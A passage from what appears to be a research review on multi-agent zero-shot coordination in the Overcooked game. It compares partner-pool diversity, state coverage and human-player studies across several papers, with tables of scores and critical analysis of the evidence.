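Cooperators trained with more varied pools often do better with strangers, but extra conventions are only one possible reason. Varied partners also take the cooperator into more situations, and many pools mix beginners with experts. Some experiments keep the partners the same and change one of these other factors. Others make the partners more varied and check whether the cooperator improves.

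### Unfamiliar situations

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) give three reasons why agents that do well in self-play can fail in cross-play. One of the agents may have trained badly, or their conventions may clash. They may also follow compatible strategies but differ in small ways, such as timing, that put each in situations it has never seen. The researchers played with the agents Carroll and colleagues had put online. In Cramped Room, leaving plates on several counters made an agent stand in a corner or keep putting down and picking up the same onion. The agent could have carried out every remaining step, so a clash of conventions doesn't explain the failure.

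A small guessing game isolates this cause. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button controls two light bulbs, an even-numbered one that lights up for a cat and an odd-numbered one for a dog. Bob sees which bulb lights up and guesses the animal, for 10 points if right and −10 if wrong. He can always guess correctly from whether the bulb's number is even or odd, whichever button Alice prefers, so the two do not need a convention.

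Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents, each an Alice and a Bob, in self-play. The agents failed with new partners because they had overfitted to particular buttons. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with the Alice from every pair. The random Alice followed no convention, so it can only have helped by showing Bob every bulb. Training Bob with a pool of Alices that had different conventions for which button to press could have had the same effect, and a researcher who saw only the scores might have credited the variety of conventions.

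To test this explanation in the kitchen, the researchers trained ten agents by a modified form of self-play.

1. Let every pair of agents play together, and save every tenth state of their games.
2. Train each agent with a copy of itself, starting each episode from a randomly chosen saved state.
3. Repeat both steps for ten rounds, keeping the total amount of training the same as in ordinary self-play.

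Different agents never train together, so they cannot settle on a shared convention through practice. The table gives average scores for these agents and for ten trained by ordinary self-play.

| Layout | Ordinary self-play: with a copy | Ordinary self-play: with other agents | Saved states: with a copy | Saved states: with other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
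| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the first two layouts, ordinary self-play agents already work well with one another, so there is no coordination failure to explain. In Forced Coordination, the gap between self-play and cross-play falls from 61 points to 8. Roles are fixed in that layout, so agents have few conventions that could conflict, and unfamiliar situations are a natural explanation for most of the original gap.

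Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage of states causes most of the gap in the original kitchen, and that the kitchen is therefore unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. The evidence from the two loops is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The gap shrinks by 40% in Coordination Ring, to 71 points, and by 58% in Counter Circuit, to 44 points. Part of the remaining gap in Coordination Ring exists because some agents found faster routines and scored about 300 with their copies. No pair failed completely in either layout. Even so, the largest remaining gap is in Coordination Ring, where the two directions of travel are equally good and clashing conventions should matter most.

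The saved states may also teach conventions. Suppose an agent that prefers to walk clockwise starts an episode halfway through an anticlockwise lap, with both chefs facing that way and carrying onions. The quickest way to earn a reward may be to finish the lap. The agent can then learn to work anticlockwise even though its only practice partner is a copy of itself. The states also come from games between the same ten agents that are later paired for testing, so the experiment does not measure how the agents would do with partners from outside the group.

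The experiment does refute the idea that an agent must practise with varied partners to cooperate with strangers in these kitchens. Varying the situations in which practice begins can also work, partly because both chefs see everything. Gessler and colleagues point out that each chef can then work out the best joint plans from the current state alone, and the pair fails only if the two choose plans that conflict immediately.

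### Kitchens with hidden recipes

The same researchers built a new version of the game, OvercookedV2, in which better coverage of states should not be enough. Each chef sees only nearby squares. The recipe varies and is shown on a sign, which a chef must be near to read. In the layouts designed to test coordination, one chef can see the sign and the other needs to know the recipe. A correct soup earns 20 points, and a wrong one can lose 20.

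The layouts differ in what strangers can use to coordinate. In the Grounded Coordination kitchens, the informed chef can take a reward penalty to press a button that shows its partner the recipe. The Test-Time Protocol kitchens have no button, but the chefs find out whether each soup they deliver was correct, so they can work out what a signal means as they play. The Demo Cook kitchens have neither the button nor this feedback, but the informed chef can start the soup itself, and its partner has to treat the choice of ingredient as a hint.

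Agents trained together avoid the penalty for using the button by inventing private signals, such as leaving an ingredient on the middle counter. Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four methods and paired them with others trained the same way. In these experiments, Other-Play randomly swaps the ingredients' identities during training so that agents cannot rely on a signal tied to a particular ingredient. The table gives average cross-play scores.

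| Layout | Self-play | Self-play from saved states | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

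The agents trained from saved states averaged between 137 and 192 points with copies of themselves, but their scores with strangers were negative in four of the six layouts. Unfamiliar situations therefore cannot be the whole explanation. A chef that knew nothing about the recipe could get zero by delivering nothing. The negative scores in the Test-Time Protocol kitchens mean that the pairs lost more from wrong soups than they gained from right ones, as they would if each chef misread the other's signals. In the simple Demo Cook kitchen, saved states raised the score from 36 to 112, so unfamiliar situations caused part of the difficulty there.

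Fictitious Co-Play, the only method of the four with a partner pool, scored highest in the first four layouts and lowest in the last two. All of its scores were far below those of self-play agents paired with copies of themselves. Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small pool and suggest that a larger one might help. The cooperator may also learn little about the button from this pool, because self-play partners avoid the penalty for pressing it and so may not have learned how to respond when the cooperator presses it.

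These results limit the claim about states to the original kitchen and similar games. When one player has information that the other needs, an agent can recognise every situation on the grid and still not know what its partner means.

### Too few environments

An agent can also come to depend on the layout of one kitchen. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Jha and colleagues trained a single self-play agent on many generated kitchens. This method, called cross-environment cooperation (CEC), improved coordination with unfamiliar partners even though the agent practised only with itself. But when Jha and colleagues also varied the partners, standard networks performed poorly.

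One reason varied kitchens might help with partners is that they force an agent to respond to what it sees. An agent that always works in one kitchen can memorise a sequence of moves, then fail when a partner disrupts it. If so, CEC works much like the saved states, by giving the agent practice in more situations.

Zhang and colleagues combined both kinds of variety in Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). They first train several self-play agents, each on many generated environments, and save early, middle and late versions of each. They then freeze this pool and train a cooperator with it on varied environments. Six training runs supplied the partners, which differed in some of their habits, such as which way to walk round a loop. The cooperator's network also learns to predict the next state of the game. The full objective is

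$$\mathbb{E}_{m,p}\left[J_m(c,p)\right]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\ln P(s_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)\right].$$

Here $J_m(c,p)$ is the score of cooperator $c$ with partner $p$ in environment $m$, $z_t$ is the network's summary of the game so far, $a_t$ is the cooperator's own action, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the prediction task. To predict the next state $s_{t+1}$ well, the network has to predict what the partner will do.

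The clearest test uses the task in which both agents must choose the same goal out of two. Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary self-play, FCP, CEC and CECP with familiar and new partners, and with the goals in familiar and new positions. All four methods did well when the partner and goal positions were both familiar. Self-play and FCP failed when the goals were in new positions. CEC could handle new goal positions but did worse with new partners. When both were new, it scored about half as much as CECP.

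The result makes sense because some conventions work however the goals are arranged. Two copies of an agent that always goes to the more northerly goal will meet wherever the goals are, so they can keep this rule when the goals move. The agent will still fail to meet a partner that prefers the southern goal. Varied environments therefore remove habits tied to particular places but leave general rules intact. The result is evidence against the view that varied environments can replace varied partners, at least in a task where success depends almost entirely on the choice of convention.

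The comparison with CEC is weaker evidence that varied partners produced CECP's advantage, because CECP also has a prediction task that CEC lacks. In Overcooked, removing that task clearly lowered CECP's cross-play scores throughout training. A fairer comparison would add the prediction task to CEC without changing its partners.

The wider Overcooked tests have the same limitation, because they paired agents with others from the same method. Both agents in a CECP pair had therefore trained to deal with varied partners, while neither agent in a CEC pair had. In these tests, CECP averaged higher scores than the other methods in the five standard layouts, although it had not trained on any of them and the single-kitchen methods had trained on each. It also did better than CEC in 100 further generated kitchens, where the single-kitchen methods failed. CECP also came first with a human proxy,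 which gave every method the same partner, and in a separate study with 73 people.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a simple classifier could tell from the cooperator's internal state if its partner came from early, middle or late in training. It could do so for CECP, with accuracy rising as the episode went on, but not for CEC. CECP also adapted its behavior to the partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it held an onion, the upper pot needed one more and the pot on the right needed two. It tended to use the closer pot on the right when its partner was skilled, leaving the partner to add the last onion, but with a beginner it more often went to the upper pot, where it could complete a soup alone.

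The researchers acknowledge that the agent's internal state reflects a partner's general skill more than its intentions. The agent could learn to tell skill levels apart by training with the pool's saved versions, even if every partner followed the same convention.

### A more varied pool that did worse

The most direct challenge to partner diversity as the cause comes from a study that increased it and got worse cooperators. In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) built their pool for the kitchen with a quality-diversity algorithm, which searches for the best solution of each of many kinds.

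1. Divide the possible teams into 1,000 cells according to three counts: onions picked up, dishes picked up and ingredients put in pots. Each count runs from 0 to 10 and has ten levels.
2. Start with an agent that reinforcement learning has already trained. Create new teams by changing the weights in the last part of its network, or by swapping partners between two saved teams.
3. Let each new team play. Save it if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the team already there.
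4. Shift later changes towards those that improved the collection, and continue until 25,000 candidates have played.

The researchers compared this pool with existing pools from FCP, MEP, TrajeDi and HSP, which gives partners random preferences. They used the same learning method to train a cooperator with each pool in six kitchens. They then tested the cooperators with partners from ZSC-Eval, the collection that Wang and colleagues chose so that its members call for different responses.

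To measure variety in behaviour, Hedayatian and colleagues counted how often each team completed various subtasks and calculated how widely the counts spread. The measure is

$$V=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\ln(\lambda_i+\varepsilon),$$

where $\lambda_1,\ldots,\lambda_5$ are the variances of the counts along the five directions in which they vary most, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents the logarithm of zero. Doubling the standard deviation in all five directions raises $V$ by about 6.9. A second measure, the variance of the teams' scores, captures differences in skill. A third combines event counts with scores and ranks the pools in the same order as $V$.

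The researchers also measured how much each cooperator relied on knowing its partner. The cooperator plays half an episode with one training partner and half with another, and they subtract its score from what it earns when the first partner stays throughout. If a cooperator earns 100 points with an onion-carrier but 70 when a server takes over halfway, the loss is 30. A large loss suggests that the cooperator had adapted to the first partner and handled the change poorly.

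| Pool | Variance in skill | Spread of event counts ($V$) | Average loss when the partner changes | Normalised score with test partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | 16.36 | 7.46 | 11.84 | 0.38 |
| MEP | 16.97 | 6.65 | 9.82 | 0.47 |
| TrajeDi | 16.24 | 7.24 | 6.59 | 0.46 |
| HSP | 14.32 | 8.61 | 32.81 | 0.51 |
| Quality diversity | 4.77 | 10.34 | −8.55 | 0.24 |

The quality-diversity pool has the widest spread of event counts but produces the worst cooperator. Its spread exceeds HSP's by 1.73, equivalent to about 41% more variance in each of the five directions. Across the five pools, the test score has a rank correlation of −0.4 with this spread, 0.3 with variance in skill, and 0.7 with the loss when the partner changes. Hedayatian and colleagues conclude that a pool helps if it leads the cooperator to model its partners, and that behavioural diversity alone poorly predicts whether a pool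 helps.

The first half of this conclusion rests on little evidence. Five pools in random order would give a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Much of the pattern also depends on one unusual pool, the quality-diversity pool. Without it, the correlation of 0.7 falls to 0.4, and the correlation for event counts changes from −0.4 to 0.2. The researchers also trained only three cooperators per pool. The test partners resemble HSP's pool because both come from randomly weighted events, which may partly explain why HSP ranked first.

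The loss when a partner changes is also hard to interpret. A cooperator may lose points because it expects the first partner's behaviour to continue, or because the second partner finds the kitchen in an unfamiliar state. A pool of near-identical partners would produce almost no loss, however well the cooperator modelled them. The quality-diversity cooperator did slightly better when its partner changed, which suggests that it hardly adapted to any partner and that a new one may sometimes have got a stalled game moving again.

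The quality-diversity pool differs from the others in its range of skill as well as in event counts. The FCP, MEP, TrajeDi and HSP pools contain agents saved at different stages of training, so their partners vary far more in skill. The test collection also includes less skilled partners, and practice with such partners accounted for much of FCP's success. Adding earlier versions of its agents to the quality-diversity pool would show how much of the poor result comes from not having them.

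All of its partners also descend from one trained agent and share most of that agent's network. They may pick up different numbers of onions and dishes but move in the same way and lack the same conventions. The search spread its partners over three event counts, and the diversity measure was higher when event counts were more spread out, so a high value was almost guaranteed. A pool of partners chosen because they require different responses might have done better.

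Teiletche and colleagues give another reason why variety can do harm. If partners behave incoherently, the cooperator may learn to compensate in ways that are useless or damaging with a realistic partner. A chef whose partner keeps scattering onions might learn to clear the counters before cooking, which would waste time with anyone else. A varied pool therefore needs partners that are worth adapting to.

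The experiment refutes the simple rule that a wider spread of behaviour produces a better cooperator. Covering more conventions could still help, since event counts don't measure how many conventions a pool covers.

### Predictable and unpredictable partners

If partners' skill matters as well as their variety, a designer needs a way to choose among the many versions that training produces. In *Diversifying Training Pool Predictability for Zero-shot Coordination*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2024) choose partners that differ in predictability. They argue that a cooperator trained only with predictable partners develops fixed habits, while one trained only with random partners learns to work alone.

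An observer network watches self-play agents during training and tries to predict each agent's next action and, in one version, its intention. The predictability of an agent is

$$\sigma=-\frac{1}{M}\sum\left[-\ln P(\text{actual action})-\ln P(\text{actual intention})\right],$$

where the sum runs over $M$ recorded sequences of play. Counting actions alone, an agent whose every move the observer expects with 90% probability scores about −0.11. If all six actions look equally likely, the score is −1.79.

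The pool has a fixed size, and the program groups the agents in it by predictability. When the pool is full, a new version replaces the oldest member of the largest group. This keeps agents with a range of predictability while favouring those from later in training, whose behaviour is usually more purposeful.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the resulting cooperators with ones from FCP, TrajeDi, MEP and Behaviour Diversity Play, which trains partners to have distinct identities.

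| Layout and test partners | FCP | Best of the four older methods | Predictability of actions | Predictability of actions and intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents | 271 | 278 | 294 | 299 |
| Coordination Ring, self-play agents | 103 | 112 | 121 | 120 |
| Asymmetric Advantages, human proxy | 229 | 255 | 261 | 277 |
| Coordination Ring, human proxy | 88 | 105 | 103 | 114 |

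The new pools generally did better, though one version did slightly worse with the human proxy in Coordination Ring. The self-play test partners came from different points in training, much like the new pools, and this similarity may have helped the new pools' results.

The gain may have come from more practice with competent partners rather than from predictability. Of the 36 partners in the FCP pool, 12 were unskilled, compared with seven in the pool chosen by predictable actions and five in the one that also used intentions. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a pool with the same mixture of early and late versions, chosen without regard to predictability.

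A further comparison supports mixing skill levels in the training pool. Cooperators trained only with unpredictable agents did worst overall, but those trained with mixed pools did better than those trained with only fully trained agents when the test partner acted at random. Beginners are useful, as in FCP, but a pool can contain too many.

An agent's predictability is a poor guide to its conventions. A chef that always goes clockwise and one that always goes anticlockwise can be equally predictable once the observer has seen them move, and two agents with the same convention can differ in predictability if one makes more mistakes. If the researchers' method of selecting versions raised the scores, it did so without directly selecting for new conventions.

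### Practising with a noisy copy

Yan, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, do without a population altogether. In their method, E3T, the practice partner follows

$$\pi_p=\varepsilon\pi_r+(1-\varepsilon)\pi_e,$$

where $\pi_e$ is the learner's own current policy, $\pi_r$ picks actions at random, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of random choices. The learner's policy supplies skill, and the random actions supply variety. With $\varepsilon=0$ this is ordinary self-play.

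The learner also has a network that predicts its partner's next action from the partner's recent behaviour, and it uses this prediction to choose its own action. The copy that acts as its partner receives a randomly generated prediction instead. This may vary the copy's behaviour more purposefully than random moves would, because the copy sometimes chooses its action based on a wrong prediction of what the learner will do.

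Yan and colleagues report that MEP can take over 15 hours to train a cooperator for one layout on a single graphics card, compared with less than one hour for self-play. They also report that E3T trains much faster than population methods and performs as well or better in Overcooked. This suggests that training with a noisy copy of the agent can produce a good cooperator in this game without a population.

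Yan and colleagues prove that practice with the noisy partner limits how much skill the learner can lose. Let $\pi'_e$ be the best response to the mixture, and let $\alpha$ be the largest possible reward in one step. Then

$$J(\pi'_e,\pi_e)\ge J(\pi_e,\pi_e)-\frac{4\alpha\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The guarantee is very loose. No pair can earn a discounted total above $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$, and the guarantee allows a loss that large when $\varepsilon=(1-\gamma)/4$. With a typical discount factor of 0.99 and rewards that cannot be negative, the bound is uninformative once more than 0.25% of the partner's actions are random, so the practical case for E3T depends on its test scores.

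Those scores fit Gessler and colleagues' explanation. A partner that makes random moves puts the learner in many situations that exact copies would never reach, and this may be most of what the original kitchens require. E3T's success could also mean that part of the benefit of MEP comes from the random behaviour that MEP's bonus rewards. Because E3T also adds the prediction network, its overall score does not isolate the noisy partner's contribution.

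Random actions rarely produce a different convention. Suppose 30% of the partner's choices are random, spread evenly over six actions, and an alternative routine requires ten specific moves that the learner's own policy would never choose. The partner makes each of those moves with probability 5%, so it completes the routine about once in ten trillion attempts. In the rendezvous task, a learner that always goes west would practise with a partner that wanders but keeps turning back west. It would get better at handling delays and detours, but get almost no practice with a partner that consistently goes east.

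## Studies with human players

Most tests of cooperative agents use artificial partners, because games with people are slow and expensive to collect. Carroll and colleagues tested agents with both artificial and human partners when they introduced the Overcooked environment. They compared agents from self-play and from strict population-based training (PBT) with an agent trained with a model of human play.

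### Tests with a human proxy

Carroll and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and recorded them playing in pairs. After discarding incomplete and very poor games, they had 12 to 17 games per layout, each about 1,200 steps long. They split each layout's games into two groups and trained one network on each group to predict a player's next action, a kind of imitation called behaviour cloning. They used one network as a practice partner and kept the other, the human proxy, for testing.

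The networks were imperfect substitutes for people. They sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so a fixed rule made them act at random after three steps in the same position. When paired with copies of themselves, most of them scored about as well as an average human pair in three layouts, but they did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

The cooperator was trained by reinforcement learning with the first network, the human model, as its partner. In every layout except Forced Coordination, it began in self-play and switched gradually to the human model, because agents that started with the human model tended to let it do all the work. The researchers also trained a "gold standard" agent with the proxy, to show how much reward an agent could get after training with its test partner.

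The self-play and PBT agents scored very well when paired with themselves but far worse with the proxy, where they struggled even to match an agent that simply imitated people. The cooperator trained with the human model did much better with the proxy and came closer to the gold standard. The proxy's mistakes lower the best score any agent can reach with it. But the self-play and PBT agents fell well short of the gold standard, which had the same partner, so those mistakes explain only part of their drop.

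A planning program showed a similar pattern in the two layouts where the calculation was feasible. At every step, it computed a nearly optimal plan for both chefs and made the first move planned for its own chef. It did well with a copy of itself and badly with the proxy, largely because it assumed its partner would move as efficiently as possible. Planning with an exact model of the proxy raised the score. Planning with the other human model often left the pair stuck in a loop, partly because the agents in these tests had no randomness to break it.

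### The study with 60 people

Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people and paired each with only one kind of agent (a between-subjects design). Everyone played all five layouts in the same order, for 400 steps each. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both other agents in three layouts and about as high as the better of them in the remaining two.

An analysis of variance, which tests whether groups differ by more than chance would explain, showed a clear effect of agent type ($F(2,224)=6.49$, $p<0.01$). In pairwise comparisons, the agent trained with the human model outperformed those trained with self-play ($p=0.01$) and PBT ($p<0.01$).

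These figures leave out 41 of the roughly 300 games. In some, the person did nothing or the recording was too short. In many others, the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way. The researchers suspect that these participants were testing the agent's limits because they knew it was an AI. With the uncooperative games included, the effect shrank to $F(2,250)=4.10$. The study again reports $p<0.01$, but that value of $F$ corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.02. The advantage over PBT remained significant, while the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance ($p=0.06$). Excluding such games makes sense in a study of cooperation, but it removes some of the partners that an agent is least likely to have met in training.

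### Fixed habits

Carroll and colleagues describe what went wrong in several games, although they call these observations speculative. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot, while people used both. An agent would wait for its partner to deliver a soup from the top pot while the person filled the bottom one.

In Coordination Ring, self-play and PBT agents usually kept to one direction for any given part of the task. People had no such preference, so agent and person often collided, and kept colliding until the person gave way. The agent trained with the human model was more flexible. When it carried a plate to collect a soup, it took the shorter path even if the person was in the way, but when it carried onions, it tended to adapt to the person's route.

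A narrow population would produce such habits, but this study remedied them with a single practice partner rather than a wider population. The results therefore show that self-play and a three-member PBT population prepared agents poorly for people, but not how a larger or more varied pool would have done.

The human model might instead have helped because it acts less predictably than a self-play agent and so leads its partner into more situations, in which case its resemblance to people may not matter. The researchers thought this unlikely because PBT, which should also make agents more robust, had the same problem, and because planners can handle any situation but still did badly with the proxy.

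The comparison with PBT is weak evidence because a population of three offers little variety. The planner's failure is better evidence. Unfamiliar situations cannot explain it, so it shows that a wrong assumption about the partner can be enough to lower the score. Unfamiliar situations may still cause failures in trained networks.

Carroll and colleagues accepted that training on enough different situations might recover most of the lost reward, and proposed training one agent on many layouts. Jha and colleagues later trained an agent this way using self-play, and Zhang and colleagues report that it worked well with people. Gessler and colleagues' experiment with saved states also supports the alternative explanation, but it used only artificial partners.

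### How the later studies differ

Later human studies use the same game but differ in who played, for how long, and with which agents.

| Study | People | Layouts | Length of a game | Who met which agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 60 | 5 | 400 steps | Each person met one of three agents |
| Strouse and colleagues | 114 | 5 | 300 steps (1 minute) | Each person met every kind of agent over 20 games |
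| Zhao and colleagues | Not reported | 5 | 400 steps (1 minute) | Each person met one agent |
| Sarkar and colleagues | 25 | 2 | 40 seconds | Each person met all four agents, twice per layout |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | 2 | 200 steps | Each person met all six agents |

If every participant plays with every agent, a skilled player raises all the agents' scores, so differences in skill do not favour one agent. Participants also learn as they play, and randomizing the order of the agents spreads the effect of that practice across them. If each participant plays with only one agent, nobody brings habits from an earlier partner, but chance differences between the groups matter more. With 60 participants and three agents, for example, each group has only about 20 people.

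Strouse and colleagues found that Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) had the highest average score across the five layouts. It beat self-play, population play and an agent trained with a model of human play, each at $p<0.001$. In each layout, it did at least as well as the others.

FCP agents moved in 35% of steps, and they moved more often than the other agents in every layout except Forced Coordination, which may mean that they collided less. In layouts with two pots, they used their preferred pot about 55% of the time. People had a similarly mild preference, whereas the other agents relied heavily on one pot. Using both pots equally does not prove that an agent responds to its partner, though, because choosing a pot at random would give the same result.

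Zhao and colleagues tested MEP, which gives partners a bonus for varied actions, alongside FCP and TrajeDi. MEP had the highest average score across the five layouts and scored about as well as pairs of people. They reported no significance test. For self-play and PBT, they reused the scores from the 2019 study, reasoning that the procedure was the same and each person had met only one agent. But participants were not randomly assigned to the old and new agents, so differences between the two groups of people may account for part of the gap between those agents' scores.

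The videos from this study show MEP agents taking on more roles than self-play and PBT agents. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play and PBT agents only loaded pots, while the MEP agent also delivered soup when its partner was busy. In Cramped Room, the self-play and PBT agents only plated soup, while the MEP agent also carried onions. In Counter Circuit, the MEP agent could both pass onions across the counter and serve soup. However, the videos compare MEP only with self-play and PBT, so they do not show whether the bonus was needed. An FCP agent might have learned the same roles.

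Zhang and colleagues had people play Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit with different agents. Their cooperator, which is trained with varied partners in varied kitchens, scored significantly higher than FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and two other agents. People also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

### CoMeDi and the skill of its partners

CoMeDi trains partners to be incompatible with one another and uses mixed-play to discourage sabotage. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, 25 people played with a CoMeDi cooperator and three others. The others were trained with the same method without mixed-play, with ADAP, which rewards partners for choosing different actions in the same situation, and with plain self-play. The table gives the average number of dishes served, as well as the results with two artificial partners, the PBT agent and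 the agent trained with a human model from the 2019 study.

| Layout and partner | CoMeDi | Without mixed-play | ADAP | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring, people | 3.68 | 2.48 | 2.24 | 2.08 |
| Coordination Ring, PBT agent | 3.42 | 1.58 | 0.72 | 2.70 |
| Coordination Ring, agent trained with human model | 3.43 | 1.81 | 1.10 | 2.38 |
| Cramped Room, people | 4.72 | 4.28 | 3.36 | 3.68 |
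| Cramped Room, PBT agent | 4.55 | 3.49 | 2.79 | 4.36 |
| Cramped Room, agent trained with human model | 4.91 | 4.46 | 2.77 | 4.51 |

CoMeDi scored significantly higher with people than the other three agents did in both layouts ($p<0.001$). It also scored higher than an expert human partner, who averaged 3.25 in Coordination Ring ($p=0.045$). That comparison involves only one expert and a separate group of eight people, so it is weak evidence that CoMeDi exceeds human performance.

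The comparison between the two versions of CoMeDi comes closest to isolating the effect of the partner pool. Both cooperators trained in the same way with eight partners, and the pools differed only in whether they had been trained with mixed-play. In Coordination Ring, mixed-play raised the cooperator's score with people by 1.2 dishes, or nearly half.

The pools also differed in skill, however. In that layout, partners trained with mixed-play served between 4.92 and 5.99 dishes with copies of themselves, while those trained without it served between 2.75 and 4.56, so even the weakest partner in the first pool outscored the strongest in the second. The cooperators trained with these pools served 5.36 and 3.06 dishes, respectively, with their own copies. In Cramped Room, where the pools were closer in skill, the cooperators' scores with people were also closer. CoMeDi may have won in the ring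 mainly because training with more skilled partners made it better at cooking.

Skill does not explain every result in the table. In the ring, the self-play agent served slightly more dishes with its copy than the cooperator trained without mixed-play did (3.47 against 3.06), but it served fewer with people. This fits a benefit from training with varied partners, although the difference with people was only 0.4 dishes.

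### Which conventions people follow

Sarkar and colleagues also checked whether people needed a cooperator that knew several conventions. They took 5,000 situations from the CoMeDi agent's games with people and used a classifier to estimate which of the eight partners in its pool each situation suited. The classifier matched 2,349 situations in Coordination Ring and 2,124 in Cramped Room to one partner with a probability above 50%. The table shows the distribution of these matches.

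| Partner in the pool | 1 (plain self-play) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 4% | 15% |
| Cramped Room | 5% | 25% | 0% | 1% | 45% | 11% | 4% | 9% |

In the ring kitchen, the plain self-play convention fitted people's play in half of the situations where the conventions differed, and it was the most frequent convention for 20 of the 25 people. In Cramped Room, it fitted only 5% of these situations, and two conventions found later in training fitted most of the rest. A single self-play run can therefore, by chance, learn a popular convention in one kitchen and an unpopular one in another.

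No player followed one convention all the time. One person matched partner 8 in 65% of the relevant situations and partner 1 in 27%. A cooperator that identified this person's favourite convention at the start and never reconsidered would have been wrong for a sizeable part of the game.

Three of the eight partners in the ring matched almost nothing that people did. Training with them may still have made the cooperator more robust, but partners that are incompatible with the rest of a pool may not resemble anyone the cooperator will meet.

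These percentages warrant caution. More than half of the situations did not clearly match any convention. The classifier could choose only among the eight conventions that CoMeDi had found, so it would have missed any others that people used. The situations also came from games with the CoMeDi agent, so people may have been following its lead and might have behaved differently with one another.

The self-play agent had the lowest score in the ring even though most people often followed a convention like its own. The participants' comments suggest one possible reason. They described an agent that froze after the first soup, stood in the way holding an onion, or did not know what to do with a plate when a pot still needed onions. Those failures look more like trouble with unfamiliar situations than disagreements over direction, so remedies other than a wider choice of conventions might also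 have worked.

### People adapt too

Unlike a fixed proxy, a person can learn an agent's habits during a game. In the 2019 study, the self-play and PBT agents in Cramped Room always took the same path to deliver a soup, even when someone was standing in it. People noticed this and kept out of the way. Carroll and colleagues suspect that such adjustments explain why the agent trained with a human model had a smaller advantage with people than with the proxy.

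When people adapt to an agent, their scores may hide its faults. Suppose an agent always goes clockwise, and its partner starts the other way. If the partner is a person who notices after 15 seconds and follows the agent, the pair loses at most a quarter of a one-minute game. The pair could lose the whole minute if the partner is a proxy that never changes direction. The same fault therefore looks much less serious in the human score.

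People can adapt to an agent during a game, so team scores measure the person's flexibility as well as the agent's. Recording who gives way after a collision or who changes direction first would help separate the two, as would comparing early and late scores from the same game. If a team starts badly and recovers while the agent's routine stays the same, the person has done the adapting.

Short games also limit what an agent can demonstrate. In 40 seconds, most pairs in the CoMeDi study served only two to five dishes, so a single blocked corridor could reduce the score substantially. The agent had little time to learn a person's habits, and the person had little time to tire of the agent's. One participant said that the CoMeDi agent sometimes broke an established flow. Sarkar and colleagues explain that the agent has no memory, so it can abandon a convention it has been using with the person.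 This might matter more in a longer session.

The results of a human study can also depend on which layouts it uses. The CoMeDi study used two and left out Asymmetric Advantages. In that layout, CoMeDi's cooperator served 2.94 dishes with the agent trained on human data, while plain self-play served 4.52. With the PBT agent as partner, CoMeDi's cooperator served 5.27 and self-play served 2.51. Either agent could therefore have done better with human players there. Two layouts are also too few to show whether an agent's advantage depends on the layout.

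### Scores and preferences

People do not always like a partner they score well with. In the FCP study, the agent trained with a human model and the agent from population play made similar numbers of deliveries, but participants significantly preferred the agent trained with a human model ($p=0.003$). One participant noticed that some partners moved around them, while others got stuck until the participant stepped aside. Two pairs can deliver the same number of soups even if the human player in one of them has to do all the stepping aside.

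Some of a team's score may not come from cooperation. In Cramped Room, either chef can cook and serve without help, and one participant believed that the CoMeDi agent could have earned the same score alone. Comparing each pair's score with the agent's score beside an idle partner would show how much the person contributed. In Forced Coordination, neither chef can deliver a soup alone, so any score requires both chefs.

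In the CoMeDi study and Zhang and colleagues' study, the agent with the best score also had the best ratings. Ratings are still worth collecting because they can distinguish between agents with the same score, but they cannot show why one agent is better. For example, a player may call an agent adaptable because it recognises conventions or because it stays out of the way.

### Whether a wider pool was the reason

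In most of these studies, the winning agent differs from its rivals in several ways, so the scores with human players do not show how much each difference contributed. MEP differs from FCP in both its diversity bonus and how it samples partners, and the cooperator from Zhang and colleagues combines varied partners with varied kitchens and a prediction task.

Strouse and colleagues tested a version of the FCP cooperator with people after training it without the earlier, less skilled versions of its partners. It delivered significantly fewer soups than the full FCP cooperator ($p<0.001$). This is good evidence that practice with less skilled partners helps an agent cooperate with people, but not that practice with more conventions does.

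A direct test would vary only the training partners' conventions. In Coordination Ring, for example, researchers could train one cooperator with clockwise partners and another with partners that go both ways, matching the two pools in size and skill. They could then compare the two cooperators in games where the person starts out anticlockwise. None of the studies in the table above made this comparison with people.

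### When artificial partners give the same answer

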